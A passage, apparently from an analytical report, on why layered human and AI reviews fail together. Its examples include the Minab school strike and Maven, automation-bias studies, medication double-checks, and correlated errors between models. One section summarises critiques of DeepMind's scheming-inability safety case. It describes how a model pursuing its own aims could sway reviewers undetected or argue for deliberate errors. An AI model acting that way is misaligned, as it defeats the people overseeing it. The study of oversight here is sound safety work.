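A human check should have followed in the last 24 to 48 hours. Albergotti says reviewers usually look over the targets again and, if they notice an anomaly, ask for software to compare satellite images taken at different times. The comparison would have supplied separate facts, but reviewers with outdated information had little reason to suspect an anomaly and request one. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone did so for Minab.

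Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether this vetting took place. Reviewers were also busy, as hundreds of locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post.

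Specialists in preventing civilian harm, who might have looked for a school, did not assess the site, according to EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports from the same investigation that this was because cuts had reduced CENTCOM's team of such specialists from ten people to one.

Palantir's Maven software connected many of these steps. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes it as merging radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a "common operating picture". Bloomberg's sources said military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. Some CENTCOM staff had expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but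 it did not. Maven also handled current images, which could in principle have provided a separate check on the old records. None of the reports describes it comparing the two for this building.

### Whether AI was to blame

Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human intelligence work. They said analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups Minab with mistaken US strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021. Outdated data can also cause such mistakes without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the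 Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an old map.

Later reports gave AI a larger role. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts. Erfan's headline has the Pentagon blaming AI, which overstates the findings in the article. Palantir told Bloomberg there was no evidence its software was at fault and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

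These accounts could both be true, because Palantir denies that the software malfunctioned, while the reported finding is that people trusted it too much. People created the wrong record and failed to correct it, Maven passed it on, and some staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir says it was never meant to do. Mistakenly believing in a safeguard can be worse than having none, because a reviewer who thinks the software has checked a record's age may not check it personally, which is a form of automation bias.

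AI may also have contributed by speeding up targeting. Maven cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Even if Maven's recommendations were at least as accurate as a human planner's, the pace left people less time to find errors.

Accounts differ on Claude's role. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude was apparently not decisive in choosing targets. The second account fits the Minab site better, because the military already had it on file as a fixed target. Claude could have repeated the wrong label in a summary, and if it summarized only the target file, it could not have included the analyst's 2019 note, which was in another system.

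### Limits of the case

The Minab case provides no evidence about model refusals. There are no reports that anyone asked a model whether to attack the school, or that a model had the chance to decline. A model might well have failed to refuse too, since the request would have described a naval base, but that is conjecture.

There is almost as little evidence on legal review. The lawyers may have approved the target because the record was wrong. They may equally have seen only a long list, or have raised a concern that a commander dismissed. Shared data would have caused a joint miss only in the first case.

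We also can't tell from one disaster how often the layers fail together. Dividing one school by the first day's 1,000 targets, or by the 13,000 that US and Israeli forces had struck after a month, would not give a reliable rate, because nobody has published how many outdated records the checks caught or how many other wrong targets went unnoticed.

The military could have learned more. Analysts, usually from the DIA, normally review all the relevant images and intelligence after a notable strike. According to Cohen's sources, nobody had ordered that review by early July, and CENTCOM had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the review. Even so, commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used lessons about old records from such a review.

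### Second sources, age limits and warnings that block approval

A second source helps only if its information comes from a different origin. Two databases that copied the same DIA entry would agree about Minab, and both would be wrong. A recent satellite photograph, a public map or a business directory could each have contradicted the entry, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

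Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. This would take little effort, but an enemy could put a false school on a public map to protect a real base. The software should therefore send conflicting targets for closer review rather than remove them automatically. A match is only weak evidence that a target is valid, because a map may leave out a school that opened recently.

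CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes of this kind. The Yeshiva World, relaying Bloomberg, reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, that analysts use more public information, and that staff must do more to refresh planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the military's master database, so anyone who consults that database directly can repeat the same error. The changes also concentrate more of the checking in Maven, so if it misreads an image, everyone downstream who relies on its reading will share the mistake.

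An age limit would deal with old records even when no second source disagrees. If, for illustration, 3% of buildings changed use each year, about 19% of seven-year-old records would be wrong (1 − 0.97⁷), compared with 3% of one-year-old records. A record's age has to be measured from when somebody last observed the building. If it were measured from when somebody last opened or edited the entry, the repeated reviews at Minab would have kept making the record look recent.

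The limit also needs to be enforced. CNN's sources described warnings that commanders could bypass. A stricter system would block a target's release until somebody entered a newer observation. If commanders need an exception for emergencies, a named officer who did not propose the strike could sign for it and give a reason. At the same 3% rate, about 81% of warnings about seven-year-old records would be false alarms because the buildings hadn't changed, and people who see mostly false alarms learn to click through them. Refreshing the oldest records before a crisis would reduce the number of warnings.

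Checking targets takes time, and delay can also lead to deaths. A missile launcher may fire or move within minutes, and an attacker who waits loses the surprise available in the opening hours of a war. But the Minab compound was a fixed site, and planners had years to recheck it. If a fresh check took 15 minutes, checking 1,000 such targets would take 250 hours, or a little over eight hours for 30 analysts. A commander in a hurry could strike the targets with recent records first and hold back the rest until analysts had checked them.

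An age limit would seldom delay a strike on a moving launcher, because the military usually finds such targets in new drone or satellite images. It would mostly delay strikes on buildings that have been on file for years, which will normally still be there the next day.

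## When reviewers follow the model or lean on each other

Reviewers with accurate records can still repeat one another's mistakes. Suppose an immigration agency asks an AI model whether a visa holder is the man named in a foreign arrest warrant. The two men share a name and a year of birth, but the file lists different birthplaces. The model reports a match. An analyst reads that answer, sees that the name and year agree, and approves it. A lawyer sees the approval, assumes the match is correct, and considers only whether such a warrant justifies cancelling a visa. The agency cancels the wrong man's visa, although the model, the analyst and the lawyer all had the file with both birthplaces.

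The analyst repeated the model's error because of automation bias. The lawyer checked less carefully because the case had already gone through another layer of review. Relying on earlier review in this way can also let through errors that did not come from the model.

People can also rely on a check that never happened. An analyst may treat the model's failure to refuse as clearance, assuming that a model with safety training would have declined an improper request. But the model may have answered because the request concealed its purpose, or because the customer had negotiated looser filters. Similarly, a manager may take the lawyer's approval as proof that staff confirmed the facts, when the lawyer only assumed they were right. If staff were relying on the lawyer to question anything doubtful, then nobody checked the facts.

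### How advice changes which errors people catch

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how often people correct a model's errors with and without AI help. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions. The questions were about whether an AI assistant was deceiving its user, whether a household robot should carry out a task, or matters of fact. In each of three conditions, three people answered each question, and the researchers took their most common answer as the group's.

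In the first condition, raters worked unaided. In the second, they saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, each with a short reason. In the third, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it rated likely to be right. Raters could edit those answers.

The unaided groups answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and Sonnet answered 65.3%, but they often failed on different ones. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse happened on 15.5%. On the questions held back for testing, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of the two models.

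Sonnet's suggestions changed which questions the groups got right but barely changed their overall accuracy. The second and fourth rows of the table follow from the study's published figures.

| | Unaided | With Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Human accuracy where Sonnet was right | 76.2% | 83.5% |
| Human accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
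| Questions that both got wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |

Overall accuracy understates the loss because it averages the questions Sonnet got right with those it got wrong. Sonnet answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly, so a modest gain in the groups' accuracy on those offset most of a much larger fall on the rest. But a joint miss can happen only when the model is wrong, and the groups' miss rate on the questions Sonnet got wrong rose from 63.3% to 79.4%.

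The same figures imply that, across all the questions, the unaided group's errors had a correlation of about 0.39 with Sonnet's, compared with about 0.62 for the group given suggestions. The unaided raters never saw Sonnet's answers, so their correlation presumably arose because some questions are hard for everyone. With the suggestions, human errors matched Sonnet's about as closely as Gemini's did.

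Gemini's help similarly lowered accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong, from 36.2% to 21.8%, but raised overall accuracy to 64.5%. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the decline.

Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's top choice on a deception question was wrong but another candidate on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see which candidate was Sonnet's top choice. Sonnet's reasons may have persuaded them. In one example, raters had to guess which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. All three unaided raters guessed correctly, but all three who read Sonnet's explanation chose the other reply. The explanation's objection was that the preferred reply mentioned a movie "without prior context". This was reasonable on the evidence the raters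 had, because the study had left out the earlier conversation.

The robot questions come closest to a safety review. On detailed plans that were unsafe, the unaided groups made the wrong decision 10.3% of the time, compared with 18.8% with Sonnet's suggestions and 15.1% with Gemini's help. All the unaided answers to the robot questions came from only 11 people, so a few careful raters could account for part of the difference.

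Shi and colleagues' comparison is observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies, with no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when being scored but not when advising the raters, so their advice may have differed from the scored answers. The raters were also members of the public, not lawyers or intelligence analysts, who might be harder to sway.

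### Where advice improved review

An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026), found a milder effect. It tested more than 420 online participants and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 1,886 questions. On the main test set, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the human groups 49.9%. The humans were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so they had few chances to correct it.

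The researchers then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed participants its two likeliest answers with explanations. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came on questions the model had answered correctly, where there was no error for a second layer to catch.

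Unlike in the study by Shi and colleagues, advice did not reduce the number of model errors that participants corrected. This may be because unaided participants did so badly on the chosen questions that they had little accuracy to lose.

The most encouraging results come from a court. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, July 2026) studies debt cases in which the defendant never responds and the court may rule for the creditor by default. California law still requires the creditor to prove certain facts, such as the date of the last payment. The researchers built an assistant that checks seven requirements and links each recommendation to a highlighted passage in the case file.

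Researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant, with up to ten minutes per case. With the assistant, average accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%, and the time spent on each requirement fell by about a quarter. In 18 cases, the creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed. Unaided students missed this in seven of those cases, and assisted students missed it in one.

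Assisted students also caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they tended to get slightly fewer of those requirements right than students who had never seen its recommendations. This effect was in the same direction as the one Shi and colleagues found, but much smaller.

| | Shi and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Worledge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Deception, safety, facts, preferences | Mixed questions on which the model had low confidence | Finding required facts in a court file |
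| Reviewers | Online raters | Online raters | Law students with training |
| Advice shown | Up to three answers with reasons | Two answers with reasons | One recommendation with a link to the evidence |
| Model's accuracy alone | 65% | 38% | About 93% |
| Human accuracy, without and with advice | 62.5%, 61.7% | 28.4%, 38.3% | 88%, 94% |
| Correction of the model's errors | Fell sharply | No clear change | Fell slightly |

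The task probably explains much of the difference. A student can check the cited page for a payment date, which is quicker than searching some 55 pages for it. A rater who reads an argument that a chatbot is honest has no such page to check. The students' training also gave them a definite standard to apply, and the highlighted passages encouraged them to look at the evidence. But the studies differ in all these ways at once, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

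As models improve, overall accuracy becomes a worse guide to whether people still catch their errors. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet was wrong on 35% of questions, so the 16-point fall on those questions reduced overall accuracy by 5.6 points. The court assistant alone scored about 93%, a point below the students who used it. With a model that is wrong only 7% of the time, the same fall would reduce overall accuracy by about 1.1 points, which a small gain on the other questions could outweigh.

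The court result may also weaken with time. Students used the assistant for one session, whereas court staff who see it succeed for months might stop opening the citations. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, which could detect such a change.

### Google DeepMind's reliance on human oversight

Google DeepMind argued that its model could not covertly cause severe harm, partly because staff would oversee it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, from April 2026, objects that the company never specified what that oversight would be. The published argument leaves out who reviews the model's work, who may approve it and how quickly anyone could intervene.

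The external reviewers also doubt that oversight of employees is a good guide to oversight of AI. A model can produce more work than people can read, and many copies of one model can make the same error at once. Staff who see mostly good output may trust it more and check it less. Automation bias, time pressure and frequent false alarms would make their checks even weaker.

A model that pursued its own aims could exploit that trust. The reviewers point to DeepMind's tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. The models in the studies of advice were presumably trying to give correct answers. If a model made errors on purpose and argued for them, its misses and the staff's could overlap even more than in those studies.

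DeepMind had acknowledged some of these doubts, including the risk that large volumes of AI-written code would weaken review. The external reviewers don't show that DeepMind's oversight would fail. They spent about four person-months on the review, had little contact with the company and couldn't tell whether it had used the argument to decide on deployment. But the results from Shi and colleagues make the company's reliance on staff look riskier, because people who judge well on their own may do much worse after seeing a model's answer.

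### Sagan's case against adding more guards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States rushed to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. Don Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) summarises Sagan's three reasons and adds examples.

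Adding a safeguard can create a new way for several safeguards to fail together. Aircraft designers gave the DC-10 airliner several hydraulic lines, but in one accident damage to a single part of the fuselage cut all of them. An extra guard might be working for terrorists. If an AI tool were added as another check, and the analysts and lawyers started to read its summary instead of the file, an error in the summary could mislead both groups.

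People may also shirk, which means doing less because others share the job. More than 100 people took part in reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman suspects that the mistake went unnoticed partly because there were so many reviewers. That is a guess about one accident, but an analyst who knows that a lawyer will see the file next has the same reason to review it less carefully.

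Finally, people who feel protected may take greater risks. An agency might ask for weaker filters because its staff check every output, or a commander might propose more doubtful targets because lawyers can reject them. The reviewers then receive more harmful cases, and even if they stop the same share as before, more get through.

How much shirking matters depends on how quickly effort falls as reviewers are added. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) tested Sagan's illustrative figures, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compared this with a gentler assumption, that each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table shows the share of harmful cases that all reviewers miss under each assumption, if each reviewer would catch 75% when working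 alone and their misses are otherwise independent.

| Effect of each added reviewer on the others | One reviewer | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Multiplies effectiveness by 0.95 | 25% | 8.3% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 | 25% | 13.1% | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| Subtracts 15 percentage points | 25% | 16% | 16.6% | 44.4% |

Under Sagan's figures, adding a third reviewer makes the group slightly worse, and five reviewers do worse than one. Under the mildest assumption, a 5% loss of effectiveness per added reviewer, every addition helps a great deal, but the joint miss rate for three reviewers is 3.4%, more than double the 1.6% without that loss.

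Bunn notes that there were no public data on the size of the effect, and that extra people can also improve each other's performance. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, but a larger force may stay and fight. Similarly, a lawyer might be more willing to oppose a commander if a colleague supports them.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security force in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three ideas. Common faults could make extra guards harmful, and shirking made those faults worse, but greater risk-taking alone did not make the system backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so evidence about real second checkers is more useful.

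### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Westbrook and colleagues observed that nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but that only about 1% of the checks were fully independent, according to the systematic review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026). In most of the checks, the second nurse already knew what the first had found. Those checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

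A hospital that counted signatures would have concluded that the safeguard was working. An organization deploying AI would have the same problem if it recorded only whether staff and lawyers approved each use.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* reports why nurses in children's wards skipped a separate check. It describes the second check as "performative at best" because nurses lacked the people and time to do more. Some also thought repeat checks were pointless for a familiar patient and drug. One nurse explained that if a dose "was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Lawyers who clear the same kind of AI use every week could easily come to think the same way.

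Second checkers can skip most of a check, even in an exercise about errors. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving patients opioid drugs, participants typically completed only one of the seven steps in the double check. The step they completed most often was checking the dose, and fewer than half did it.

Other studies are more favourable to double-checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found that double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of missed doses. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of hospital records, found that errors were less likely to cause harm where staff had double-checked the medicine. Neither result shows that the second check was the cause, since wards that double-check may also be better staffed or more careful in other ways.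 The intensive-care study also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking is better than single-checking, partly because most studies didn't record whether the checks were independent.

On this evidence, a second check may help, but a high completion rate is a poor reason to think so. The comparison with AI layers is imperfect because two nurses do the same job, while a lawyer who accepts the analyst's facts without checking them may still notice that the plan is illegal. The nurses' experience is most relevant to facts that both the analyst and the lawyer are supposed to verify.

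### Judging before seeing the model's answer

The obvious way to stop reviewers from following the model is to have them record a judgement before they see its answer. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the unaided groups corrected far more of Sonnet's errors than the groups that saw its suggestions, which suggests that those first judgements would be useful.

A reviewer might write down the right answer and then abandon it after reading the model's explanation. An organisation could prevent that by locking the first answer and sending every disagreement with the model to another person. Shi and colleagues propose this remedy but did not test it. In their data, only the humans or only Sonnet was right on 28.2% of questions, so that person would have had to review more than a quarter of the cases.

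That person may struggle to decide who is right. The researchers tried automatic rules for choosing between the human and AI answers in 260 set-ups. Even with the best rule for each set-up, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points worse than those of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Safety reviewers don't always have to decide immediately, though. The agency in the visa example could leave the visa in place until someone had compared the birthplaces.

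Reviewers who judge unaided first would also lose the time the assistant saves. The law students needed about 49 seconds per requirement unaided and 37 with the assistant. The procedure makes most sense when the decision is hard to reverse and the evidence is short enough to read in full.

The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case also each read it alone and listed their concerns before discussing it as a group. They recommend this practice to avoid group-think, but they had no comparison team that started with a discussion, so they can't say how much it helped.

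### Hiding other layers' verdicts

Reviewers could also see the evidence without the verdict. The nursing review recommends that the second nurse work from the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. For AI, Shi and colleagues cite research by Rishub Jain and others in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its conclusion.

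Xu and colleagues offer weaker support. When they split questions into parts and gave people the uncertain parts, the gains were no longer concentrated on questions the model had answered correctly. They attribute this to participants not seeing the model's answers, but their description of the method says participants did see them. The technique also failed on deception. The model split a suspicious conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, none of which addressed whether the assistant in the conversation was being deceptive.

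A reviewer who can't see the model's verdict still depends on the model if it chooses the evidence. In the visa example, the model might leave out the birthplaces, so the analyst would still need the original file.

Hiding all of the analyst's work from the lawyer would be wasteful. The analyst may know far more than the lawyer about how names and dates vary between countries' records, and the lawyer often needs the analyst's findings to give any advice. The lawyer could instead receive the facts and their sources without the analyst's recommendation to approve. Each person who signs could also list which facts they checked and which they assumed. If the lawyer had written "identity assumed, not checked", the manager could not have mistaken the approval for proof that somebody had compared the birthplaces.

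Hiding approvals only partly reduces shirking, because reviewers still know that other layers exist. An organisation could use planted cases to test whether reviewers check less carefully when they expect another review.

### Limiting workload

These procedures work only if reviewers have time to follow them. Staff at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on a default-judgment request with more than a dozen requirements, or around 20 seconds per requirement. The court granted all 92 requests in a sample, although Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to require rejection. The unaided law students, who had up to ten minutes, rejected eight of 11 cases with such defects.

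Time alone may not explain the difference, because the students also had a checklist and had just completed their training. In the study by Shi and colleagues, taking much more time did not consistently make people more accurate. A caseload limit gives reviewers time to read the evidence, but they could spend it rereading the model's argument.

The staff time is easier to calculate. The Los Angeles court receives up to 30,000 of these requests a year. At four minutes each they take 2,000 hours, and at ten minutes they would take 5,000. A court that can't hire more people would have to let cases wait or review fewer of them closely.

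Sending staff only the cases on which the model is uncertain would save time, but it could remove the cases where people are most useful. Xu and colleagues found that the model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors on deception questions. Shi and colleagues found 39 unsafe robot tasks on which the human group was right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts. Staff who saw only the tasks on which Sonnet's answers varied would have had no chance to stop any of those 39.

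Under a safer rule, staff would review every case in which a mistake could deprive someone of life, liberty or livelihood, plus a random sample of the rest. When there are more serious cases than reviewers can read properly, the organisation should delay the extra cases or add staff. If it raises the daily quota instead, the records will still show a human approval for every case, but reviewers will have less time to check whether the model was right.

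## When reviewers use the same or similar AI models

A lawyer can repeat an AI model's mistake without seeing its answer, by consulting a similar model. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to prepare patient records for a research company. Some of the records describe addiction treatment, and in this example the law lets the hospital share those only with the patient's written consent. The model doesn't account for that rule, so it doesn't refuse. A compliance officer asks a chatbot to list the plan's legal risks, and the hospital's lawyer looks up the law with an AI research assistant. If both tools run on the model that prepared the records, they may miss the rule too, and all three checks could fail for the same reason.

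The root cause is the gap in the model's knowledge, and the coupling factor is the model itself. Neither reviewer saw the first model's answer, so automation bias toward that answer need not be involved, and hiding it from them would not help.

### How a human review becomes partly an AI review

A lawyer can use a model to summarize files, research the law or draft advice. The summary can leave out a fact, as in the earlier example of the 60-page target file, and the research can leave out a rule. If the model drafts the advice, it also supplies the reasoning, and the lawyer edits an argument instead of making one.

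Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a lawyer working alone would miss 10% of the cases that the first model missed, but 60% when relying on a similar model. If the lawyer relies on the similar model in half of these cases, the conditional miss rate is 35% (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60%). The organisation still has the same lawyer and sign-off, but the review lets through three and a half times as many of the first model's misses as it would if the lawyer always worked alone.

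### How common AI use is in legal and compliance work

In Texas, 62% of attorneys used AI in 2026, up from 30% two years earlier, according to the State Bar of Texas's *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026). Their most common use was legal research. Of those who used AI, 63% used ChatGPT, so about 39% of all attorneys surveyed used that one product for at least some work.

In-house lawyers, who are closest to the legal review layer, also use AI often. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 56% of them use it at least three times a week. It describes most use by lawyers as "surface level", such as summarising documents. Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) reports that 80% of legal professionals who use generative AI rely on it for legal research. Bloomberg Government's *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced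 AI, Despite Risks* (2026) reports that 64% of company litigation departments were using customised generative AI tools.

Survey estimates of AI use among compliance staff are less consistent. Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026) questioned 193 compliance, ethics, risk and audit leaders. More than 83% reported using AI, but only about 25% said their organisations governed it strongly. In a survey by the compliance software company NAVEX (2026), 49% of respondents used AI to assess and score risks and 27% used it in investigations. Appel (2025) reports a lower figure from a Nasdaq survey of 103 compliance officers, in which about 36% of financial firms used AI in compliance.

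Several of these surveys come from companies that sell AI tools, and the surveys differ in their questions and respondents. They still establish that an organisation can't assume its lawyers work without AI. None of the figures shows how often reviewers use the same model as the system they are reviewing, and none is specific to military lawyers. A product's name doesn't show which model it uses either, because a legal research tool may run on a general-purpose model from one of the large developers.

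### How often models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If each answers 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA to remove this effect:

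CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA compares two models' agreement with the agreement expected by chance from two independent models of the same accuracy. It is zero if the models agree no more than chance predicts, and positive if they tend to give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. It also takes account of the probability each model assigns to each answer.

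By this measure, models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions. A reviewer's model may approve a wrong answer because it would have given the same answer.

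Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure on more than 350 models. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with the one-third expected from random guessing. On another, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models from different companies. When both were wrong, one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer more than 99% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

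A reviewer who can only approve or reject can be wrong about a harmful case only by approving it. For the layers, how often two models are both wrong therefore matters more than which wrong answer they choose.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave 15 open-weight models from five families the same true and false claims and counted how often two models accepted the same false one. Their main comparison used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for same-family pairs and 0.26 for different-family pairs. But different-family pairs still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another kind of probe, the joint rate was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

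Correlation produces only part of the overlap. Among families with more than one model in the study, the models' error rates alone would have made pairs jointly accept about 5% of false claims. Correlation added 4.9 percentage points for pairs from the same family and 3.8 for pairs from different families. Using different families therefore lowered joint acceptance by about one percentage point, from nearly 10%. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so an organisation would learn much more from testing a particular pair of models than from checking who made them. When the rate of yes answers was matched, pairs of ordinary text answers jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% for the probes.

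Models built for different purposes can share errors too. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with decision models, which return only a probability for each permitted answer. Both kinds graded essays, chatbot replies and other work against written criteria. On the items behind the 84 most confident mistakes of a decision model called Jev, three language models made the same mistake in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% if errors had been independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

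Some of these mistakes are debatable. When several people had graded an item that Jev got confidently wrong, they had usually disagreed about it, so the models may have settled on a reasonable minority view. Shared training may also have contributed to the mistakes. Perplexity built the Decider on a Qwen model, and its training code uses an OpenAI model to label artificial examples. An organisation that bought the Decider to check an OpenAI model might not realise that the two are related.

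### Fake photographs in legal disputes

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), a study of fake evidence, supports Shi and colleagues' finding that errors overlap less between a person and a model than between two models. Tan and colleagues collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars and spoiled food, and had six image generators each make a fake version of every photograph. They showed 20 images to each of 136 members of the public, and all 1,400 to four AI models from three developers.

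Correctness correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models, but only at 0.26 to 0.34 between the people and any one model. The average model caught 44% of the fakes, so if the four models' errors were independent, about 9.9% of the fakes would have fooled all four. The actual figure was 38.8%.

Much of that gap arises because some generators make fakes that are harder to detect. The models caught nearly every image from Alibaba's generator but only about 6% of those from Google's strongest one. The published detection rates imply that all four models would have missed about 29% of the fakes if their errors had been independent within each generator's images. Differences between generators therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the gap. The risk remains in a real dispute, because a forger can choose a generator whose fakes the models usually miss.

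The people caught 65% of the fakes but also rejected 36% of the real photographs, while the models rejected none of the real ones. Most people were right and most models wrong on 18.8% of images, and majorities of both groups were wrong on another 15.2%. Most people were therefore right on a little over half of the images that most models got wrong.

These were lay people who knew that some images were fake and had no case file. A lawyer might do better by asking for the original file or questioning the photographer. But a lawyer who asked another model whether the picture looked real would probably lose much of the benefit of human review, because the models often missed the same fakes.

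### How many independent reviewers a panel is worth

A formula from survey statistics expresses overlapping errors as a loss of reviewers. Score each of n reviewers 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and suppose that all have the same error rate p and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average score is then p(1 − p)/n multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For independent reviewers the multiplier is 1, so the panel's average is only as reliable as that of a smaller independent panel of this size:

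effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 independent ones. Adding more reviewers with the same correlation can never raise the effective number above 2 (1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 independent judges. Rounding this to two would imply a correlation of about 0.44.

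The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. In two further tests, the best member beat the panel. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. The expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

Kohli tested whether the models were just failing on sentences that people also found difficult, as measured by disagreement among the 100 people. In the main test, this difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall. Some items may be easy for people but hard for every model, and a human reviewer adds the most on those items.

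The effective number describes how reliable a panel's average is, whereas a joint miss happens only when every layer misses. Three reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful cases, with a correlation of 0.44, count as 1.6 independent reviewers. Applying the product rule to 1.6 reviewers gives a joint miss rate of 2.5%, but Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate 4.65% under the common-shock model and 3.20% if difficulty varies smoothly from case to case. An organisation should therefore use the effective number as a warning about overlap and estimate the joint miss rate separately.

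### Grading how independent an audit is

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading each audit of an AI system from 0 to 3 on three questions, rather than having auditors simply describe themselves as independent. The table gives simplified versions of the questions.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What technology do auditor and audited system share? | Could someone have altered the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
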